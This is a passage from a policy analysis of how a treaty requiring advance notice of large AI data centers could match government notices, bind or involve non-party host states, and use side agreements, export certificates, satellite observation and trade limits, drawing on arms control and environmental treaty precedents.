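Some critics told Vestergaard and colleagues that their project amounted to "balancing the books for the sake of balancing the books". They replied that officials cannot tell which shipments are suspicious until they have cleared up the innocent errors. That is a good answer, but comparing records doesn't help when both states want to hide the same thing. Officials announced in 2017 that Russia had delivered at least four T-72B3 tanks to Belarus, but neither country reported them to the UN register, so there were no entries to compare.

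The exposure of business secrets is the harder problem to reduce. In the Johor example, anyone with both notices can subtract 300 from 400 and learn that up to 100 MW of computing is left for others. If the site has one other tenant, that tenant's competitors can make a good estimate of the size of its operation there, even though neither notice stated it. Withholding a figure from one notice may not help. Australia declined to give the number of missiles and launchers it had imported from the United States in 2017, but the United States reported four.

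### Who could do the matching

The two governments could compare drafts before filing. This would catch most misplaced decimals and wrong addresses, but one government could copy a false figure from the other's draft, which would weaken the check. They would do better to share only the site's identifier beforehand and send their figures separately to a treaty body, whose staff would compare them.

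The OPCW already works in roughly this way. Its staff compare the declarations and write to the states concerned, which reply on a standard form and choose a cause for the mismatch from a list. In emails, governments must refer to each mismatch by its code and not name the other country. They send confidential details through a secure electronic system or deliver them by hand to the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague. OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022) added guidance on such messages to bring them into line with the convention's confidentiality rules. The yearly report gives the number of mismatches and the number of states involved, but not the states' names.

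A treaty on data centers could use three levels of access. The staff who match notices would see both in full and would face penalties for disclosing them. Each state would see the questions about its own notice. Other parties would receive one merged record with the site's total power, its stage, and the home states of its tenants. Tenant sizes would appear only in broad bands, such as "over 50 MW", so that nobody could work out a missing tenant's size by subtracting the others from the total.

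The convention does not explicitly require states to resolve discrepancies, but a data center treaty should. It could give both governments 30 days to answer. If they still disagreed, the merged record would mark the power or the tenants as disputed without publishing the confidential figures. Recipients would then know which entry to distrust while the project was still under construction.

Software could do some of this work. Vestergaard and colleagues tested a shared ledger, a database in which users can add corrections but cannot erase earlier entries. The exporting and importing companies each record the shipment, and the system flags differences before governments add up their totals. Twelve national authorities, the OPCW and three other organisations tried it with fictional countries and companies. *Transit Matching Blockchain Prototype* (Frazar, Joslyn and colleagues, 2019) describes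 similar work on nuclear safeguards at an American national laboratory.

The chemical trial showed that people could use such a system, but not that it would reduce mismatches in real trade. Some authorities feared that the system would expose individual transactions that the convention does not require companies to declare. Others said they might have to change their laws before they could use outside software. A small staff with a well-designed form could probably match notices for a few hundred campuses without such a system, and governments would have fewer copies of the data to protect.

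## Host states outside the agreement

Staff at a treaty body can match notices only from states that have agreed to send them. If Malaysia stayed out of an agreement on advance notice, it would not have to report a data center campus in Johor, however large. Other governments would have to learn of the campus from another state or find it themselves.

### Why a treaty does not bind a non-party

Under Article 34 of the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the main treaty on how treaties work, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a state that is not a party to it without that state's consent. A legal commentary on *Article 34* traces this rule to the sovereignty and independence of states, but adds that the rule is not absolute.

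Non-parties consent to duties and rights in different ways. Under Article 35, a non-party has a duty only if the parties meant a provision to create one and the non-party expressly accepts it in writing. If the parties wrote "host states shall give notice", Malaysia would not break the clause by failing to give notice unless it had accepted that duty in writing. Under Article 36, the parties may give a non-party a right, and they can presume that it agrees unless it indicates otherwise. A non-party that uses the right must meet any conditions attached to it.

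Drafters could use Article 36 to let every host state see the notices about sites on its territory, on condition that it corrects any errors it finds. Malaysia would then have a reason to check an American notice about a data center in Johor, even if it had not joined the agreement.

Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires a state that has signed a treaty but not yet ratified it to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, until the state makes clear that it will not become a party. If Malaysia had signed the agreement but not ratified it, it could arguably breach Article 18 by helping a company hide a campus, but it would not have to file notices.

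Article 38 also leaves open the possibility that a treaty rule will come to bind non-parties as customary law. For that to happen, states must widely follow the rule and regard it as a legal duty. No known agreement yet requires notice of AI data centers, so there is no such practice to cite.

These rules do not stop the parties from agreeing among themselves about a site in Johor. A clause requiring the United States to report its companies' foreign data centers binds only the United States, so it applies even if the host objects.

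### Which notices survive

The table shows which states would still have to give notice if some of the states involved stayed out of the agreement. It covers the ways of allocating this duty between host and home state, and a rule that also requires the supplier state to give notice.

| States that have joined | Host alone notifies | Home alone notifies | Either may notify | Both must notify | Host notifies, home as fallback | Host, home and supplier must all notify |
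|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host, home, supplier | Host | Home | Host or home | Host and home | Host; home if the host fails | All three |
| Host, home | Host | Home | Host or home | Host and home | Host; home if the host fails | Host and home |
| Host, supplier | Host | Nobody | Host | Host | Host | Host and supplier |
| Host | Host | Nobody | Host | Host | Host | Host |
| Home, supplier | Nobody | Home | Home | Home | Home | Home and supplier |
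| Home | Nobody | Home | Home | Home | Home | Home |
| Supplier | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Supplier |
| None | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |

A rule that relies on only the host or only the home state produces a notice in four of the eight rows. Any rule that involves both states produces a notice in six of the rows, and adding the supplier raises that to seven. The rows are not equally likely, so these counts do not show how many campuses would go unreported.

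The entries for the fallback rule assume that the home state's duty begins as soon as the host's notice is missing. If the home state's duty began only when the host breached its own, it would never begin when the host is a non-party, because a non-party has no duty to breach. A clause that lets the two states jointly choose who reports would also fail, because a non-party is not obliged to take part.

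When the same state is both host and home, its absence can also remove two possible reports. The UAE, for example, hosts Stargate UAE and is G42's home state. If the UAE stayed out of the agreement but the United States joined, the United States would still have to report what OpenAI and Oracle planned to run there.

### Would companies choose silent hosts?

If a few states stay outside the agreement, others could follow. A company that wants to keep its plans private might build its data center in one of these states. The host would gain the investment, and a neighbor that had meant to join might then decide to wait. Each state that waits gives companies another place to build without a report from the host.

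In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) calls a state that sets itself up in this way a "compute haven", by analogy with a tax haven. He argues that states with their own rules on advanced AI would not tolerate one, since it would undercut their security and their companies. This argument leaves open whether companies would go there.

The cost of preparing notices is unlikely to change where a company builds. If a company spent 1,000 hours a year on them at $200 an hour, they would cost $200,000 a year. Stargate UAE is expected to cost more than $30 billion. If the developer had already spent $30 billion and was paying 8 per cent a year to finance it, each day of delay would cost about $6.6 million, as much as 33 years of notices. It would therefore make no financial sense to accept a slower grid connection just to avoid the paperwork. Fear of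 sanctions or of an attack on the site would be a stronger reason to look for a host state that does not give notice.

No duty to notify exists yet, so nobody can measure how much one would affect the choice of site. The evidence suggests that access to electricity and chips drives the choice. G42's chief executive attributes the UAE's appeal to its speed of delivery. Chinese companies that cannot import the best Nvidia chips have an obvious reason to rent computing power in Johor, whatever Malaysia's disclosure rules are. The partners in Stargate UAE announced the project themselves, which suggests they were not looking for a host that would keep it secret, although a press release lets them leave out the number of chips.

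The closest evidence on disclosure itself comes from China, which withdrew from the public ranking of supercomputers after American sanctions but did not move the machines.

Malaysia may soon provide a better test of whether disclosure deters developers. If its parliament passes the data center bill expected in 2027, researchers could compare new applications there with those in Thailand and Indonesia, which are subject to the same American chip rule. A fall in applications in Malaysia alone would suggest that disclosure deters developers but would not prove it, because Malaysia also plans to charge data centers for electricity they reserve but don't use.

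On current evidence, most large projects would probably stay where electricity is available. Projects with something to hide are the most likely to move, so even a few moves would matter.

### Reports from the home state

The simplest remedy is to require the home state to give notice of sites anywhere in the world, similar to the Antarctic Treaty's rule on expeditions. This requires nothing from the host.

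The home state's notice, however, would cover only what its own companies do. Suppose the United States joined the agreement, the UAE did not, and companies from other non-parties took the 4 GW of the Abu Dhabi campus that lies outside Stargate UAE. American notices would then cover 1 GW of the campus's 5 GW. If a local company built and ran a campus entirely for itself, there would be no foreign home state to report it.

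### A side agreement with the host

A host that will not join a treaty may still agree to one part of it. The best precedent comes from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. They were the only parties, but many of the American missiles were in Western Europe.

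Article XI of *The INF Treaty* gave each side the right to carry out inspections on the other's territory and in the "basing countries" where the missiles stood. The United States could not by itself give Soviet officers access to British or Belgian soil, so three days after the treaty it signed a separate agreement in Brussels with Belgium, West Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. In the text published by the US Department of Defense, the five countries agree to help the United States meet its obligations, including those on inspection. The US president's message to the Senate, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message*, says the agreement confirmed that the five would permit the inspections. The Soviet Union made similar arrangements with its own allies.

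The Los Angeles Times' *For NATO Allies, Political Relief but Military Concerns* reported that, under the agreement, Soviet inspectors would go to bases in Britain, West Germany, Belgium and Italy to count 429 American missiles. The Netherlands also signed, so the agreement covered its base even though no missiles had arrived there yet. The yearly limits given by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation allowed each side up to 185 short-notice inspections over thirteen years. The inspections ended in 2001 and the treaty itself ended in 2019, after each side had accused the other of violations.

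For data centers, a host could promise in a page or two to tell the treaty body the location, power, chips, owner, operator and date of each large project. It could accept the treaty's notice clause in writing under Article 35, or sign a separate agreement, as the basing countries did. A host that chose Article 35 should ask for an exit clause, because under Article 37 it could otherwise drop the duty only with the parties' consent.

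A side agreement would also help with Taiwan, whose status might keep it out of a treaty. Scher and colleagues note that Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear sites under a three-way arrangement with the United States. They suggest a similar arrangement for AI chips.

The INF basing countries had more reason to cooperate than a data center host would. They were American allies, and the missiles belonged to the United States, which had already agreed to destroy them. The UAE would be disclosing information about a campus that its own company is building, and it would probably want something in return. But a data center host would only have to fill in a form, whereas the basing countries let a hostile army's officers onto their bases.

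The remedy also covers only the host states that sign. If Malaysia signed and Thailand did not, a company could avoid notice by building in Thailand.

### Confirmation from the buyer's government

Nuclear exports provide a model for involving a host when it needs something. INFCIRC/153 is the IAEA's template for agreements with states that have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons. It requires a state to tell the IAEA in advance about substantial exports of nuclear material, normally at least two weeks before anyone prepares it for shipping.

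Paragraph 94 covers exports to a state where the material will not be under IAEA safeguards, the system of accounts and inspections. The exporting state must arrange for the IAEA to receive the recipient state's confirmation of the transfer within three months of the recipient's taking responsibility for the material. The duty therefore stays with the exporter, which has accepted it, while the state outside the agreement only confirms the transfer.

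Suppose the rule applies to chips, the United States is a party to the treaty, Malaysia is not, and a manufacturer sells 20,000 Nvidia chips to a company in Johor. The United States would report the planned sale to the treaty body and make the export licence conditional on a letter from the Malaysian government confirming the quantity and address. If no letter came, the treaty body would know that 20,000 chips had gone to an unconfirmed site, and the United States could refuse the next licence.

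Advance notice cannot wait until three months after delivery, so the exporter would have to obtain the letter when the customer orders the chips. A confirmation of receipt also does not show who will use the chips. In the nuclear system, the paragraph matters mainly for exports to states that have nuclear weapons, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty bars parties from exporting nuclear material to other states unless safeguards apply to it there. The paragraph's drafters relied on that ban for the riskiest buyers and used confirmation for the rest.

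### Observation from outside

Satellites can observe a site whether or not its government has joined the agreement. Arms control treaties have relied on them for decades as part of "national technical means", a term that also covers other remote sensing. In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, each side agreed to use such means and not to interfere with the other's.

A non-party makes no such promise, so it can hide what it builds. If the UAE moves part of its campus underground, as Reuters' sources expect, outside observers will have less to photograph. Scher and colleagues provide for surveillance of non-parties in their draft agreement but do not require any party to carry it out, because they expect governments to do so in their own interest. A government that finds something may keep it secret to protect its methods.

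A treaty body could still use commercial satellite images to open an entry for each large site that nobody has reported. The entry would give the site's coordinates, an estimate of its power and the date of the first picture, and the body would ask the host to correct it. Poorer parties without their own satellites would benefit most. But the entry would come too late to serve as advance notice and would not identify the owner or tenants. Other governments would know where to direct their questions but would need another remedy if the host refused to answer.

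### Trade limits in other treaties

Parties can also make it costly to stay outside the agreement by refusing certain trade with non-parties. Three environmental and arms control treaties use such restrictions, though each leaves a way for some trade with non-parties to continue.

| Treaty | Limit on trade with non-parties | What a non-party can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances, 1987 | Parties may not buy the listed substances from non-parties or sell to them | Trade normally if the parties find that it complies fully and it has submitted data to show this |
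| Basel Convention on hazardous waste, 1989 | Parties may not send waste to non-parties or take it from them | Sign a separate agreement that protects the environment no less well |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Parties may not trade chemicals on the first and second lists with non-parties | Import chemicals on the third list if its government signs an end-use certificate |

The end-use certificate is the most useful of these for data centers. The importing government must state the type and quantity of the chemicals, their intended use, and the name and address of each end user. It must also promise that the buyer will use the chemicals only for permitted purposes and will not pass them on.

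A treaty on data centers could require a party to get a certificate from the host government before exporting a large batch of AI chips to a non-party. If the certificate also had to state the planned power, operator and opening date, the host government would in effect be giving advance notice without joining the treaty. This would work only if the state supplying the chips is a party and requests the certificate early enough.

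It is hard to say how much trade limits have contributed to membership. Every member of the United Nations has joined the Montreal Protocol, but a fund under the treaty also pays developing countries' costs, and manufacturers found substitutes for many of the banned substances. The United States has never joined the Basel Convention and still trades waste with other rich countries under separate arrangements, which the convention allows. That exception may have removed one reason to join. Losing that reason would matter less for a notice treaty, because its parties need the information more than they need other states to join.

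*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and colleagues as evidence that treaties with a trade component are much more likely to achieve their aims. The study supports this only indirectly. It found that treaties about trade and finance tended to work, but it did not show that adding trade penalties makes a security treaty work better. It also found that enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice that might make other kinds of treaty more effective.

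### AI proposals that use trade limits

Scher and colleagues make the strictest proposal. Article VI of their draft requires the treaty's technical body to authorise and track every sale of AI chips. The body would presumptively approve sales to parties and presumptively deny sales to non-parties, including sales of the machines that make AI chips. Non-parties could still rent chips in a party's territory, where inspectors would monitor the chips, but the researchers note that parties could cut off that access too.

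A host that left the agreement would be even worse off than one that never joined. Article XV requires a year's notice, during which the departing state must hand over or permanently disable all its large groups of chips and its chip-making equipment. It would remain subject to Article XII, which allows parties to act against anyone developing superintelligence, whether a party or not. The measures start with sanctions and visa bans and extend to sabotage and military strikes as a last resort. The researchers acknowledge that their withdrawal conditions go beyond what they readily find in earlier treaties.

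These provisions fit a treaty meant to prevent human extinction, but they would be far too severe for one about notice. No government would sign if a later change of policy meant dismantling a $30 billion campus.

Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A new International AI Agency would set safeguards for advanced AI, and participating states would not export large quantities of the best AI chips to countries that failed to comply. A country could regain access by complying. He argues that countries could not stockpile enough chips to ignore the threat, because chips go out of date within a few years at most. The limit would also be narrow, since he and earlier co-authors estimated that these chips make up less than 1 in 400,000 of all chips.

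Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify states rather than companies, after checking that their regulation met agreed standards. Certified states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and could ban exports of specialised chips to them. The main model is civil aviation, in which the International Civil Aviation Organization audits each state's oversight of its airlines. If the American regulator finds a country's oversight below the standard, it can stop that country's airlines from operating in the United States.

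Enforcing a ban on trade with an outsider usually requires states to act together, because each is tempted to keep trading and let others bear the cost. The proposal's most original idea is that a state could keep its own certificate only if its laws enforced the limits. France, for example, would risk losing its access to the other certified markets if it kept selling chips to an uncertified host. States would then have to act together to avoid enforcing the rules.

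GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* suggests that a few major states could start the regime and others could join later. A notice treaty could adopt a small part of that regime by making advance notice one of the conditions for a certificate.

### Coercion of states that were not in the room

Malaysia could fairly complain that a few powerful governments had written the rules and then threatened to withhold chips until it obeyed. Article 34 gives Malaysia only a partial defence. A trade limit creates no legal duty for Malaysia, but a country whose data centers depend on one supplier may have little real choice.

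This complaint applies most strongly to the draft by Scher and colleagues. Its Executive Council would initially consist of the United States and China, each with a veto. Amendments would take effect once the council agreed, while other parties could only recommend changes. Malaysia would therefore have no vote on the rules even after it joined.

Belfield concedes that his proposal could be criticised, like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, for dividing states into those allowed to have a dangerous capability and those that are not, and he expects that the UAE or Saudi Arabia might resent it. He replies that American chip controls already affect the whole world market, and that his agreement would at least give countries a known way to regain access. The UAE, however, has since obtained favourable terms directly from Washington and might gain little from a treaty. Published conditions could be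 an improvement for Malaysia, which now faces a licence requirement and the threat of penalties if it tolerates evasion.

Trager and colleagues have a better answer. They would give states without advanced AI industries seats on the organization's board, so that those states help make the rules, and have its staff monitor companies for governments that lack the means. A notice treaty could do both cheaply. It could also copy the Montreal Protocol's exception and let a host that sends its notices get its chips even if it doesn't join. Malaysia could then refuse to endorse the treaty for political reasons without losing its data centers.

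Trade law is another reason for restraint. Members of the World Trade Organization generally may not ban exports to one another, though they can invoke an exception for essential security interests. A government could defend a ban on chips that might help to build weapons much more easily than a ban imposed because the host state had not returned a form. Parties should therefore begin with a delay or an extra licence condition, and refuse licences only to a host that repeatedly conceals large sites.

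### Other chip suppliers

Trade limits could also lead host states to buy chips from Huawei instead of Nvidia. A host that switched would still not give notice, and the United States would also lose the records of Nvidia chip shipments to that host.

Suppose ten non-party hosts now buy American chips, and the parties start requiring a certificate for each large order. If seven hosts comply and three switch to Huawei, other governments gain reports from the seven but lose the American supplier's reports on the other three. Whether this leaves them better informed depends on which three leave. If those hosts have the most secretive tenants, the parties may end up knowing less about the sites that worry them most.

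Belfield accepts that his agreement would encourage smuggling and rival supply chains, but points out that export controls already do. In 2024 he thought China was years, if not decades, from making advanced chips independently. Scher and colleagues estimate that Taiwan's TSMC has around 90 per cent of the market for the most advanced logic chips, although they note that China has an emerging supply chain of its own. These estimates suggest that few hosts could leave immediately, but they are a weaker guide for a treaty that has to last for decades.

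The proposals differ most on this point. Scher and colleagues make China a founding member, so Huawei would be subject to the same limits as Nvidia. Belfield thinks a group of American allies without China is more likely, which would leave Huawei outside the agreement as an alternative supplier. Such a group would have to keep its demands on hosts small, since a host is unlikely to give up Nvidia's chips just to avoid reporting an address and a power figure.

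The import ban that Trager and colleagues propose would apply regardless of the brand of chip a data center used. If a campus in a non-party ran on Huawei chips and sold computing power to European companies, the European Union could bar them from buying it until the host gave notice. Customs officers would find it very hard to trace AI through the supply chain of an ordinary product, but a direct contract for computing power is easier to identify. The ban would have no effect on a campus whose customers were all in non-parties.

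### When host, home and supplier are all outside

In the last row of the table, no rule requires anyone to give notice. This would happen if a Chinese company filled a campus in a non-party host with Huawei chips while China was also outside the treaty. No home state would have to report the company, and no exporter would have to ask for a certificate. The host could still choose to sign a side agreement. Parties could photograph the site, question former employees or refuse to buy its services, and might learn a good deal. But these steps would not oblige any government to tell them about the next campus before construction began.

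How much this case matters depends on which governments stay out. China's absence would matter less than the United States', because American companies operate data centers that represent far more of the investment Richardson and colleagues counted. If the United States did not join, every American campus with Nvidia chips in a non-party host would fall into the same row. Stargate UAE would be one of them if the UAE also stayed out.
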